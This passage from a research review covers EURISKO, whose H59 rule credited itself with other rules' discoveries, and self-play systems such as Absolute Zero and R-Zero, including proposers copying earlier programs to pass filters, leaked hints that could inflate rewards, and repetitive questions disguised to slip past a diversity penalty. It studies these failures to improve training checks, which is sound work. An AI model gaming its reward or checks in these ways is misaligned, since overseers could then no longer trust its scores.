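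Haase had changed the mechanism because he thought AM's was defective. AM reached numbers through a heuristic called CANONIZE, which took a strict test and a looser version of it and looked for a transformation *f* such that

loose(*x*, *y*) is true exactly when strict(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) is true.

In AM's case, the strict test was whether two lists were equal, and the loose test was whether they had the same length. The transformation AM found replaces every element of a list with the symbol T. The lists (a, b, c) and (7, 8, 9) both become (T, T, T), and any two lists of the same length become equal in the same way. AM made these lists of T's into a concept, which Lenat named "Numbers".

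In a 1987 paper, Haase argues that Lenat supplied part of AM's discovery of numbers himself when he named the concept. AM had produced a token, (T, T, T), but had no concept of the class of all three-member collections, and it is the connection to that class that makes the token a number.

Haase thought a second fault did more damage. CANONIZE could recognise only a handful of relations, all based on simple changes to a list, such as reordering, adding or deleting elements. Its product, a collection of identical T's, has almost no structure of that kind, so CANONIZE could do nothing with it, and AM used CANONIZE exactly once. By contrast, the heuristic that led AM to prime numbers defines the overlap of two classes. The overlap is itself a class, so the same heuristic can use it again. More generally, Haase argued that a discovery program stalls when it can't use its new concepts to form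 further ones.

Haase calls Lenat and Brown's explanation correct but incomplete. By his count, the definition of multiplication was one edit away from AM's starting concepts, and the operation that finds a number's divisors was only five edits away, so an exhaustive search would eventually have found both. He gives AM more credit for forming concepts such as numbers and primes, which it used to decide where to search next.

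This adds a third cause of AM's decline to the two that Lenat gave, and it comes from someone who had tried to build the program. None of the three involves an exploited score, which strengthens the case for treating the decline as innocent narrowing. Lenat had hoped that EURISKO's heuristics for editing heuristics would update its methods as its concepts changed. Haase noticed that the useful ones were general principles that a designer could build in from the start. But he rejected the conclusion that the plan had simply failed, because he thought a discovery program would still need to revise its own methods to keep succeeding. His analysis is about how programs form concepts, so it does not test the story of H59.

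Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, wrote in a post to the online discussion network Usenet that AM was a success for its novel behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its successes and failures. This is a little harsh on Lenat, who did run experiments on AM's agenda, although he ran them on his own program and judged the results himself.

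### A hundred mornings of selection

Lenat was open about his part in EURISKO's results. He weeded its fleet-design rules in morning reviews, after every 12 hours or so of machine time, and he rewarded the rules he "understood and liked". At that rate, the 1,300 hours of computing would come to about 108 reviews. He also caught errors that the program would have corrected only after wasting a great deal of time.

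Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. These percentages can only be an impression, since he reports no run in which EURISKO designed a fleet without him or in which he worked with a simpler search program.

People steered EURISKO in other subjects too. Lenat set it to work on games by pointing at that topic with a cursor. In number theory he tidied up its discoveries afterwards, for example replacing a valid but slow factoring method with a fast one. In chip design, the group's expert, James Gibbons of Stanford, decided that the program was working at too fine a level of detail, and the group moved it to a coarser one.

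All this makes it very hard to say how EURISKO would have drifted on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that a bad rule spawns copies of itself and their number doubles every six hours. With a review every 12 hours, one copy becomes four before someone deletes them. In a week without reviews, the number would double 28 times unless the program fixed the problem or ran out of memory first. We can't tell from Lenat's record which of these would have happened, because he kept stepping in after the first night.

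Lenat's choices also influenced how the program developed. He rewarded readable rules over rules that worked for reasons he couldn't follow. After a hundred mornings, the surviving rules reflected his taste as well as the results of the simulated battles. His choices may therefore explain why EURISKO seemed to keep to its purpose, and his rewards may also have contributed to any drift.

Lenat describes the nightly routine only for the fleet work, and doesn't say whether he followed it when H59 appeared. But people found H59 and fixed the problem, so nobody knows what it would have done to the program if left alone for a month. They noticed H59 because its score was almost the maximum. A rule that claimed only enough false credit to rank in the middle could easily have escaped notice.

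### What changed in the retelling

Most people know these stories from later versions, and some of the changes affect what the stories are evidence for. Forsyth (1984), in *The Expert Systems Phenomenon*, writes that EURISKO noticed that human rules tended to be better than its own, and so decided to delete every machine-made rule. In his version, the first rule it deleted was, luckily, the deletion rule itself. The 1983 report contains no such observation, and in Lenat's account the rule was only "one of the first" to go, so EURISKO may have deleted several others before it. Forsyth's version adds a sensible reason for the deletions and makes the outcome harmless.

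The journalist George Johnson interviewed Lenat for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), a magazine-style account of the program. Johnson describes H59 much as Lenat had in 1982, but concludes that the heuristic had, in effect, "learned how to cheat". Nothing in Lenat's reports suggests that H59 learned anything. The program happened to produce a rule that scored well. Johnson also leaves out how hard it was to build a safeguard that the rules couldn't edit, which is the part of the story that matters most for oversight.

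A still later version, by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox on the discussion site LessWrong, says that the rule credited itself with useful heuristics, whereas Lenat's 1983 report says it credited itself with conjectures. The LessWrong version adds that this caused the program to use the rule more often. That is plausible, because Lenat says that EURISKO preferred rules of higher Worth when other considerations were equal, but he doesn't report that it happened to H59. If it did, more use led to more false entries and a still higher score, which led to more use. Otherwise H59 was just a useless rule with an inflated score. Only the LessWrong version makes H59 a clear case of runaway feedback, and its claim that the program used the rule more often is an inference.

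Lenat's account of the tournaments also gained details over time. In the 1983 report he looked forward to entering again that July. A year later he told Johnson that the organisers had asked him to stay away and said they would end the tournaments if he won a third time. Both accounts can be true, since he had finished revising the report by October 1982 and the request could have come afterwards. Johnson also gives a figure of about 10,000 simulated battles, which is not in the report. Over 1,300 hours, that averages just under eight minutes a battle, which is within the 2 to 30 minutes that Lenat gives.

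Anonymous critics online go further and claim that some of the tactics broke the rules. For example, they say the published rules let a ship fire only on the enemy, so a damaged ship could not have sunk itself. They give no page references, and Lenat says that tactic was used under the revised 1982 rules, which would not be in the original rulebooks. The objection is worth checking, but the evidence for it is weak so far. *Eurisko lives*, a 2024 post on a forum for Traveller players, treats both victories as fact and leaves open only whether the organisers pushed Lenat out or he left by choice.

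### The recovered code

In recent decades Lenat said that he had kept no copies of either program. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer known as White_Flame noticed that Lenat had named AM's files in his thesis and invited readers to take them. White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a search for those names led to a public archive of old Stanford files. It held AM, EURISKO and Traveller-related material, all password-protected while Lenat was alive.

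Another programmer, seveno4, then got EURISKO running "with almost no changes" in Medley Interlisp, a modern revival of the Lisp system that Lenat used. seveno4's repository contains the code and instructions for running it, but no experimental results and nothing about H59. According to *Eurisko lives*, the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller material later.

The surviving AM files may not all come from the same version of the program. In *Douglas Lenat's AM from SAIL archives circa 1977*, white-flame warns that one of the main files is much newer than the others and that an older version may be needed. Lenat also split another file in two after finishing his thesis. Someone who loaded the files as they are might be running a mixture of versions that never produced any published result.

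The archive also holds logs. In one, Lenat (1981) starts EURISKO on 20 March and chooses not to reset it fully. The program begins looking for examples of perfect squares, and its entry for the task includes a note to credit the heuristic H7. The note supports one premise of the H59 story, that EURISKO assigned credit by attaching names to records. The session would be difficult to repeat exactly because, without a full reset, the program may have carried over material from earlier sessions.

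Nobody has published a log in which H59 appears. Lenat added three rules, H61 to H63, for the fleet game, and he was typing in other parts of that game in early June 1981. If he numbered the rules in order, H59 dates from shortly before, and logs from that period are the most likely to contain it.

With working code, someone could now run tests that Lenat's readers could not. They could check whether the recovered version has a protected level and what it protects, then run the program many times, unattended and with different random choices, and count how often a rule gets credit it hasn't earned. Until then, H59 is an existence proof from one observer. Such a proof needs only one true case, and Lenat's descriptions from 1982 and 1983 agree on the essentials. The mechanism is also plausible, because the program's rules could write to the records that determined their scores. But there is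 no control run, no log of the event, and no count of the rules and runs that produced it. Lenat says that this general kind of trick was particularly hard to prevent, which hints that H59 was not the only one, but he describes no others.

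## The Absolute Zero Reasoner and problems checked by running code

Zhao and colleagues released the code, models and training logs of the Absolute Zero Reasoner (AZR) with their paper in May 2025, whereas Lenat's readers had waited four decades for code they could run. Within six months another group had published a rerun of AZR. Wingard's *reproducing absolute zero* describes a further version by a team of three.

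AZR's model also cannot raise its own score the way H59 did. EURISKO's rules could write to the records that set their scores, whereas AZR's model only writes text. A Python interpreter works out the correct answers, and separate training code computes the rewards. This design does not ensure that the problems are worth solving.

### One program, three kinds of problem

Every AZR problem comes from a short Python program, an input, and the program's output for that input. The training code hides one of the three, and the solver has to supply it. For example, a program might reverse a word and drop the first letter of the result, so that "stone" becomes "nots".

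- In deduction, the solver gets the program and "stone", and has to predict "nots".
- In abduction, it gets the program and "nots", and has to find an input. Any input that produces "nots" counts, so "stony" is as good as "stone".
- In induction, it gets several pairs of inputs and outputs, plus a short message about the program, and has to write a program that fits.

For deduction and abduction, the proposer writes a new program with one input, and Python runs the program to get the output. For induction, the training code picks an existing program, and the proposer writes a set of inputs (ten in the printed example) and the message. The solver sees half of the resulting pairs, and its program must also work on the other half, which makes it harder to succeed by memorising cases.

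### The checks and the buffer

A new program has to pass three checks, which together form AZR's admission gate:

1. It runs on its input without an error and returns something.
2. It avoids a list of fifteen modules and functions, including those for random numbers, dates and starting other processes.
3. It gives the same output twice.

The checks take little compute and catch most broken problems, but they can miss some. In the code that Zhao and colleagues publish for the third check, both calls happen in one Python session. A program that turns a set of words into a list could therefore pass without having a predictable answer, because Python can order the set differently in the next session.

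The second check is partly a safety measure, since the training machine runs whatever the proposer writes. Zhao and colleagues give shutil, a module that can delete whole folders, as an example of a dangerous package, but their printed list omits it. They recommend using a separate service to run the code more safely. They report no case of a proposed program damaging the system, whereas EURISKO damaged its own by overwriting part of Lisp's storage.

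Every task that passes goes into a buffer of past tasks, even if it earned no reward because the solver always or never solved it. The buffers start with 256 tasks that the untrained model writes, beginning from a single example, a function that returns its input unchanged. For each new deduction or abduction task, the training code puts six randomly chosen past tasks in the prompt, with an instruction to write something different. When a batch has too few valid new tasks, the code completes it with old ones from the buffer.

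A trivial task is therefore as likely as a good one to be used as an example for later tasks. The reward can make the model less likely to write similar tasks, but it doesn't affect which past tasks the training code draws. Pu and colleagues later ran experiments that weakened or removed the gate.

### One task from proposal to update

Zhao and colleagues show an abduction task and the model's solution. The proposer wrote a function that takes a list of numbers and a target. The function keeps a running total of the list, looks for two totals that differ by the target, and returns the earlier one. Running it in Python on the proposer's input gave 1. The task passed the checks and went into the abduction buffer.

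The solver received the function and the output 1. After several lists failed, it tried [2, −1, 1] with a target of 1. The running totals are 2, 1 and 2. The last two differ by 1, and the earlier of them is 1, so the function returns 1. Python ran the function on this input and accepted the answer, although the proposer's input was different.

The paper doesn't report the rewards for this task, but if two of the solver's eight trial attempts were right, the proposer would earn 0.75 under the learnability formula. The solver makes a separate attempt for its own training, which earns 1 if right, −0.5 if wrong and −1 if it breaks the required format. A proposal that fails the checks also counts as badly formatted.

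The training code then compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type. If rewards for abduction proposals in this batch averaged 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.3, this one scores (0.75 − 0.45) ÷ 0.3 = 1. The update adjusts a single set of weights, making the model more likely to write tasks like this one and, if the solver's answer was right, more likely to give answers like that one.

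The proposer earns nothing for an impossible problem, but the solver still trains on it. The solver's reward is compared with the average across a whole batch, not just across several attempts at one problem, so a wrong answer to an impossible problem scores below average and becomes less likely, even though the solver could not have found a right one.

### Results against models trained on human problems

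These are 2025 results on small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues tested them on three coding and six mathematics benchmarks. The combined score is the mean of the coding average and the mathematics average. The last column below gives the best model in their comparison that was trained on human-written problems from the same starting model.

| Starting model | Before | After AZR | Best with human problems |
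|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 35.0 | 40.7 | none listed |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 40.1 | 53.3 | none listed |

The paper's headline claim is that AZR beat the best earlier model by 1.8 points, but the two models compared (50.4 in the first row and 48.6 in the second) were trained from different starting models. When the starting model was the same, AZR won clearly on the coding model and lost slightly on the other two. This is still impressive for a system that used no human-written problems. Among the coding models, the gains grew with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. The Llama model gained only 3.2 points, and its run also produced an alarming sample of reasoning.

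Most of the 7B coding model's gain came in mathematics, where its average rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had trained only on code. Three of the mathematics benchmarks are very small, with 30 problems in each of the two AIME competition sets and 40 in the AMC set. Thirteen more correct answers across these three sets account for about 6 points of the 15-point rise.

Jana, Sancaktar and colleagues (2026), in *GASP*, tested the released 7B coding model on 216 programming problems. It solved 17.5% of them on a single attempt, compared with 13.6% for the starting model. They also note that the released model came from a single training run, and that Zhao and colleagues chose which checkpoint to release by its scores on their evaluation benchmarks. Choosing a checkpoint this way tends to inflate the reported scores, but the outside test suggests that some of the improvement is real.

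### How much the proposer's training added

Zhao and colleagues also ran a version in which the model still wrote the problems but earned rewards only for solving them. Starting from the plain Qwen2.5-7B, this version scored 45.4, compared with 46.8 for the full system. About four-fifths of the full system's gain therefore came without training the model to propose problems.

Newer experiments in *CompassPlay* support the same conclusion. They include three AZR runs on the 7B coding model and one run that trained only the solver, scored on a somewhat different set of benchmarks. The average coding score rose from 46.6 to 55.0 with solver training alone and to 56.9 with the full system. In mathematics, solver training alone scored slightly higher than the full system, 48.0 to 47.7. With only one solver-only run, these small differences could easily be due to chance.

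The examples in the prompt seem to matter more than the proposer's reward. When Zhao and colleagues replaced those examples, six past tasks, with a fixed prompt, the combined score fell to 43.8, lower than the score with an untrained proposer.

If the system scores almost as well on benchmarks when the proposer isn't rewarded, the proposer's reward could come to favour useless problems without changing those scores much. The scores would then give limited reassurance about gaming, and someone would have to look at the problems to notice it.

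### Designs that Zhao and colleagues tried and dropped

The clearest case of a proposer taking a shortcut is in the paper's appendix. Zhao and colleagues wanted problems to grow harder by building on one another, so about half the time they gave the proposer one to three earlier programs and required it to use them all in a new one. A filter rejected any new program that left one out. If *g* was an earlier program, the new program *f* was supposed to do something further with *g*'s result.

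Instead, the model often wrote a program that returned *g*(*x*) unchanged, so that *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*(*x*). This passed the filter but added no difficulty. It could also have earned a high reward, because a copy is as hard as the original. If the solver managed *g* a quarter of the time, the copy would also earn about 0.75. Zhao and colleagues suggest running the code to detect such copies and penalising them, but they dropped the design without trying this.

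The paper does not report how often the shortcut appeared or whether it became more common during training. This makes it hard to tell whether the reward taught the model to copy, which would be self-gaming, or whether copying was just the easiest way to follow the prompt, which would be narrowing without gaming. Counting the copies in a run where the proposer is not trained would help to distinguish these explanations.

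In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues drew the example tasks from recent additions to the buffer. They report only that they saw "potential collapse" and went back to drawing from the whole buffer. A plausible reason is that recent examples carry any new pattern straight into the next batch, while older tasks dilute it.

Two other problems involved information passing from the proposer to the solver:

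- Some programs declared variables outside the main function that gave away the answer. Zhao and colleagues wrote a procedure to strip these out, but performance on the self-play tasks fell, so they left the variables in.
- Comments in the code sometimes explained what the program did. Removing them caused a significant drop in performance. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the comments contained hints, which made some otherwise impossible tasks solvable.

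Zhao and colleagues defend the leaked answers by arguing that the solver still reasons its way to a solution and may learn from doing so. That may be true, but the drop doesn't show it, because removing the leaked answers would make the self-play tasks harder whether or not the solver had learned anything from them. The hints raise a different concern, because a proposer could adjust the solve rate, and so its own reward, by adding or withholding them without changing the underlying problem. Zhao and colleagues do not report this happening.

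"Absolute Zero" also reports experiments that gave the proposer extra reward for complicated code and for variety. The variety rewards made no significant difference. Even without such rewards, the paper's measures of both complexity and variety rose during training.

### What happened to the problems and answers during training

Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, reran AZR on the 3B and 7B coding models to find out what the training changes. To measure difficulty, they collected 800 deduction problems from different points in training. The trained 7B model and its untrained starting version each attempted every problem eight times. Because the same two models were used throughout, any trend had to come from the problems.

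The problems got harder as training went on, but this doesn't establish that the later ones taught more. Zhao and colleagues found that the proposer's programs were on average slightly more convoluted than the solver's for the same job, though the prompt asks for programs whose behaviour is hard to predict. Jana and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their system, where models that were asked for a harder problem often just added constraints.

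The models' answers became less varied. Chae and colleagues measured this using entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words and low when it nearly always picks the same one. Entropy fell in both models, though it stayed higher when a model was proposing problems than when it was solving them. In the 3B model, it also stayed higher when they froze the proposer. They think training both roles at once doubles the pressure on the shared weights.

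This can happen while the programs become more varied, because entropy measures how predictable each word is given the prompt, and AZR's prompts keep changing. But low entropy in the solver could eventually weaken the proposer's reward. If all eight attempts at a problem are nearly the same, they will tend to be all correct or all wrong, and the proposer gets no reward either way.

Chae and colleagues also tried a reward that peaks when the solver is right half the time. Final accuracy fell by 2%, which suggests that this choice of target difficulty matters little in AZR.

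### Did the model learn to solve anything new?

Training can raise a model's score without enabling it to solve any new problems. Suppose the starting model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate rises from 15.5% to 45%. With 500 attempts at each, the starting model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

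Chae and colleagues found that the AZR models did better than their starting models on coding and mathematics benchmarks when given few attempts, but worse when given many. The results show no sign that the AZR models gained new abilities. They are only weak evidence that the models lost old ones, because the difference with many attempts was not statistically significant.

They add a theoretical argument that AZR can't get beyond its starting model. The training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that depends on its reward:

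new probability = old probability × weight ÷ a total that makes the probabilities sum to 1

Under the formula, an answer with zero probability therefore stays at zero, but language models normally give every possible answer at least a tiny probability. Chae and colleagues cover this case with a limit on how much the probability of such answers can grow in one step, but this growth can compound over many steps. If the limit were a factor of 1.2, an answer's probability could grow by a factor of about 80 million in a hundred steps, from one in a billion to about 8%. The formula also treats each problem separately, whereas training a neural network on one problem changes its answers to others.

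Jana and colleagues provide some evidence that self-play can get further with guidance. They collected 146 programming problems that the 7B coding model failed in 100 attempts and that remained unsolved after ordinary training on human-written problems. Their system showed the proposer one of these problems and asked for an easier version, then for a harder version of the easier one. Across three runs, the system solved 11 of the 146 at some point, though it often failed the same problem again at the next checkpoint. AZR's released model solved none, but the comparison is not very informative because Jana and colleagues had already used an AZR model to remove problems it could solve. The 11 successes also depended on people supplying the target problems.

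### A correct answer and a problem worth solving

In a deduction task, the model predicts what a program returns, so running the program almost guarantees a correct answer to check against. The check can therefore correct a model's mistakes about Python itself. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, studied a 4-billion-parameter model that often got Python's rounding wrong. Python rounds exact halves to the nearest even number, so 54.5 becomes 54, but the model usually rounded halves up. Training on answers from executed code sharply reduced this error and a similar one about dividing negative numbers.

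The guarantee is weaker when a problem also includes a written description of what the program should do. Chauhan and colleagues trained a model to misread "at most 7" as "below 7". The model then wrote word problems and programs to compute their answers. In all 431 problems they could check at the start of one run, the program contained the same misreading, so running it produced a wrong answer key. After three rounds of training on such keys, the model gave the right answer at most 3% of the time. When a model without the misreading wrote the programs instead, the trained model was right between 23% and 58% of the time.

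AZR has this gap in its induction tasks, where the proposer can describe the program in a message. The checks don't restrict the message, so a wrong description would pass. The hidden input-output pairs still come from the real program, so a solver misled by the message would at least lose its reward.

Even with a correct answer key, a learnability reward tends to steer practice away from the errors that most need correcting, which are those the model makes consistently. If the solver makes the same error on all eight attempts at a problem, its solve rate is zero. Chauhan and colleagues' system drops such problems before training, and AZR's proposer earns no reward for writing them.

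The check also doesn't measure what a problem is about. One of the abduction tasks that Zhao and colleagues print has a long introduction about deep, multi-step reasoning. Its program uses only the number of items in a list, not their values, although it is supposed to rearrange a jumbled list into a grid in a zigzag pattern. Any list of twenty items is therefore a correct answer. The task still passes the check because it runs, avoids the forbidden modules and gives the same output every time. Working out that the list needs twenty items may take some effort, but it is not the exercise that the introduction describes.

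A set of problems can also teach the wrong rule even when every answer in it is right. In Chauhan and colleagues' experiment, the problems about "at most" asked how many numbers in a list were at most some limit, and the limit itself was almost always in the list. After training with the better key, the model had partly learned to include the limit, but it also sometimes counted the nearest number above it. Asked how many of 2, 5 and 9 are at most 6, for example, it would sometimes count the 9. By the third round, 18% to 38% of its answers to questions where the limit wasn't in the list were too high. Its old misreading, which excluded the limit, had produced the right answers to these questions. The proposer had written only 4 such cases in 10,924 problems, so training had little opportunity to correct the new error.

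## Self-written problems graded by majority vote, documents or human examples

A system can check answers to questions about programs by running code, but it can't check mathematics problems in ordinary words this way. If it writes those problems itself, it also has no answer key. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the solver answer each problem several times and treats the most common answer as correct. It uses no problems or documents beyond those the starting model had already learned from. Its first results were good, but scores fell after a few rounds, and several groups have since tried to explain and prevent the decline.

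### How R-Zero turns a vote into a reward

R-Zero starts with two copies of one language model, a proposer and a solver. Each trains while the other is frozen. The proposer is prompted to write a new problem that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve, together with its answer. The training code ignores that answer and uses the solver's most common answer across ten attempts as the pseudo-label.

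The proposer's reward is

reward = max(0, 1 − 2 × |*p* − ½| − *c*)

Here *p* is the share of the ten attempts that give the most common answer, and *c* is the share of the current batch made up of this question and others worded much the same way. A question in the wrong format gets no reward.

Suppose the solver answers 12 in six of its ten attempts, 15 in three and 18 in one. Then *p* is 0.6, and the first part of the reward is 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. If 16 of the 128 questions in the batch have similar wording, *c* is 0.125 and the reward is 0.675. The pseudo-label is 12, so when the solver trains on this question, it earns 1 for every answer of 12 and 0 for every answer of 15, even if 15 is correct.

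Before that, the proposer writes 8,000 candidate questions, and a filter keeps only those on which three to seven of the ten attempts agree.

| Attempts giving the most common answer | Reward before the wording penalty | Passes the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.2 | no |
| 3 of 10 | 0.6 | yes |
| 5 of 10 | 1.0 | yes |
| 7 of 10 | 0.6 | yes |
| 10 of 10 | 0 | no |

This reward resembles a learnability reward, except that *p* measures agreement among the solver's answers rather than their correctness. If the solver makes the same mistake ten times, the question counts as too easy and the gate drops it. A badly written question can also earn the maximum reward. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) includes a question from its own runs in which a mayor gives 20 numbered houses each "a unique color" from a palette of 10, with no two neighbors alike. The answer is zero if "unique" means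 that no two houses share a color, and 10 × 9¹⁹ if only neighbors must differ. A solver that read it each way half the time would earn the proposer nearly the maximum reward. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which adapts R-Zero to models that work with images, objects more generally that the reward captures only how confused the solver is.

Huang and colleagues point out that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or ill-posed. The gate removes those cases, but it doesn't remove questions with two tempting answers.

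### Better scores from a worse answer key

Huang and colleagues checked how often the votes were right by having stronger models answer samples of the questions. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o for the first three rounds and, in a separate check, Google's Gemini for four rounds. The table shows the results for the 4-billion-parameter version, next to its average score on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Round | Benchmark average | Pseudo-labels correct, by GPT-4o | Pseudo-labels correct, by Gemini |
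|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 79% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 69% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 63% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | | 42.2% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, when the labels were best. Li and colleagues report that by the fifth round the average had fallen to 42.9, almost the same as at the start. The 8-billion-parameter version fell less, from a peak of 54.7 to 53.1.

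The two markers disagree by 8 to 14 points, perhaps partly because they saw different samples, so the true level is uncertain, but the decline is clear. One reason for it is that the questions got harder. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, the solver from round 1 got 59% of the first round's questions right but only 47% of the third round's. Voting still helped in the third round, when the majority answer was right 63% of the time and individual solvers were right 44% to 50.5% of the time.

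The proposer's reward did not reveal that the answer key was getting worse. The reward is designed to produce questions that the solver gets right half the time, and the solvers from rounds 2 and 3 scored 51.5% and 50.5% on the questions from their own rounds.

Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong labels fully explain the later fall in scores, because there was no common level of label accuracy below which training failed. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after the first round, when 70.6% of its labels were right. The 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 48.8% were. This doesn't rule out wrong labels as the cause, since a small model may simply tolerate fewer errors, but it led the group to suspect a loss of variety as well.

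Huang and colleagues also tried using a single model for both roles, as the Absolute Zero Reasoner does. Scores peaked after one round, and by the third round only 32.6% of the labels were right, against 48.8% with separate models. They suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Running the code corrects that kind of overconfidence in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, but nothing corrects it when the labels come from a majority vote.

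Training the proposer mattered more here than it did for the Absolute Zero Reasoner, at least for the smaller model. With an untrained proposer, the 4-billion-parameter version made about a third of its full gain, and the 8-billion-parameter version about two-thirds.

### Self-Questioning Language Models

Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Questioning Language Models*, use a coarser reward. They give the proposer a topic, such as algebra word problems, and reward it with 1 if some but not all of the solver's answers agree. The solver earns 1 for matching the majority answer. Over three training runs, a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations.

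Part of this gain had little to do with the vote. A comparison version that rewarded only the format of the answer reached 55.3% on linear equations, accounting for about 70% of the gain. On multiplication it reached 82.6%, so the vote seems to account for most of the gain there. Multiplication suits voting because correct answers match, while wrong ones tend to differ from each other.

For programming problems, the proposer writes five tests along with each problem, and the solver's reward is the share of tests its program passes. The proposer earns 1 whenever the solver passes some tests but not all. If one of the five tests is wrong, a correct program passes only four, so the proposer earns its full reward even when its own mistake is the only thing that makes the problem difficult. With this setup, the score on a set of competition problems rose from 32% to 39.1%.

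### Different words, same problem

R-Zero's wording penalty is meant to keep the questions varied, and removing it lowers the benchmark average by about three points. But Li and colleagues found that the penalty shrank during training while the questions became more repetitive. They describe two forms of this "diversity illusion", in which the questions look varied but the solver keeps practising the same few skills.

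The "local" illusion arises because R-Zero compares questions only within a batch. A proposer can earn a high reward for questions about polynomials in one round and repeat the same questions in the next without penalty.

The "surface" illusion arises because R-Zero compares words. It uses BLEU, a score that counts the runs of one to four words that two texts share, and groups questions that score above about 0.5. Consider these two, the first adapted from Li and colleagues:

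- Among them, a farmer's rabbits and chickens have 35 heads and 94 legs. Work out the number of rabbits.
- Motorcycles and cars fill a yard, 94 wheels on 35 vehicles. How many cars?

The two problems share almost no sequences of words, so the penalty treats them as unrelated. But both reduce to the equations *x* + *y* = 35 and 2*x* + 4*y* = 94, and both have the answer 12, so a solver that has practised one learns very little from the other.

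Li and colleagues' example of exact repetition is less convincing. Their systems generated three slightly different wordings of a question about how many ways the letters of MATHEMATICS can be arranged so that no two vowels are adjacent. They suggest that a word-overlap check would let all three through. But with R-Zero's settings, the three pairs of questions score roughly 0.63, 0.57 and 0.48, and its grouping method would put all three questions together. The questions more likely survived because they came from different rounds, which would make them a case of the local illusion.

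To compare questions regardless of their wording, Li and colleagues have a separate model turn each one into a short Python function that would solve it. The function takes the question's numbers as inputs and uses neutral names such as *x* and *y*. Without the chickens and motorcycles, the two questions above become nearly the same program. Another model then converts each program into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar programs get similar lists. Li and colleagues measure repetition by how similar two lists are.

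A second check used GPT-4o to judge whether each new question duplicated any of its three nearest predecessors. For R-Zero, the share of duplicates rose from 71% to 84% over the run. Both figures are probably too high, because GPT-4o was instructed to lean towards "duplicate" when in doubt and to count two problems as duplicates if they needed the same core method. By that standard, most textbook chapters would be full of duplicates. The rise is more informative than the level, because the instructions stayed the same.

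A falling penalty alongside rising repetition looks like self-gaming, but the proposer could also have been converging on a few high-reward topics anyway, and the penalty didn't detect the repeats. Repeating the run without the penalty, and counting duplicates the same way, would help separate the two explanations. If the proposer learned to disguise repeats because of the penalty, there should be fewer disguised repeats without it.

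### A memory of earlier questions

To fix this, R-Diverse applies the code-based measure to everything the proposer has written so far. A question loses reward if it is too close to any single earlier question, or too close on average to all of them. Old material also makes up 30% of the solver's training set, so that the solver doesn't forget earlier topics as the proposer moves on.

With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model improved in each of five rounds and reached 52.6, against R-Zero's best of 49.1. The larger model reached 56.5, against 54.7. The share of duplicates, as counted by GPT-4o, fell from 59% to 53%. Removing both the memory penalty and the review of old questions lowered the score by 3 points, and going back from code to words lowered it by 2.

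R-Diverse keeps the majority vote. On each round's questions, its solvers agreed with GPT-4o's answers 47% to 50.5% of the time, about the same as R-Zero's solvers in their first three rounds. R-Diverse therefore didn't avoid the decline by writing easier questions. This is the best support so far for the suspicion that wrong labels were not the only problem. A round-by-round count of wrong labels for both systems would strengthen it, since the vote might also be more reliable on more varied questions.

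### Documents the solver cannot see

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the majority vote with answers taken from documents. The proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 web documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The solver, which is the same model, gets only the question. Because the proposer always has information that the solver lacks, the two no longer share every blind spot.

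The proposer's reward again peaks when half the solver's attempts are right, but an attempt now counts as right when it matches the document. With eight attempts per question, the reward is 1 if the solver is right four times, 0.82 if it is right twice, 0.37 if it is right once and 0.04 if it is never right.

Liu and colleagues print two questions that the proposer wrote from one passage about the scale of the solar system. The answer to the first, from early in training, is the diameter of the Moon, which the passage states. The second, from later in training, describes an invented alien civilization whose moon orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers its star during an eclipse. The solver has to set up a ratio to find how far away the star is, and the answer is close to 149,600,000 km, the passage's figure for the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

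The later question is much better practice, but the document only partly checks its answer. The number 149,600,000 comes from the text, while the model itself worked out that this number answers the question about aliens. If the proposer had got the ratio wrong, the answer key would have been wrong even though the text was reliable. A document is therefore a weaker check than running code, but it covers far more subjects.

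SPICE raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average score on eleven benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning from 35.8 to 44.9, and the 8-billion-parameter model's from 43.0 to 48.7. R-Zero reached 39.5 and 46.3 on the same benchmarks. A version of SPICE in which a fixed 32-billion-parameter model wrote the questions did slightly worse than SPICE itself, with scores of 43.0 and 45.6.

Liu and colleagues ran several comparisons to find out what the documents contributed:

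- In one pair of runs, the smaller model scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without.
- With only mathematical documents, it scored 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning. With only general documents it scored 44.4 and 37.0. What the documents were about clearly affected what the model learned.
- With documents in place, the reward from the Absolute Zero Reasoner gave an overall score of 40.7, R-Zero's reward gave 43.6 and SPICE's own gave 44.9.

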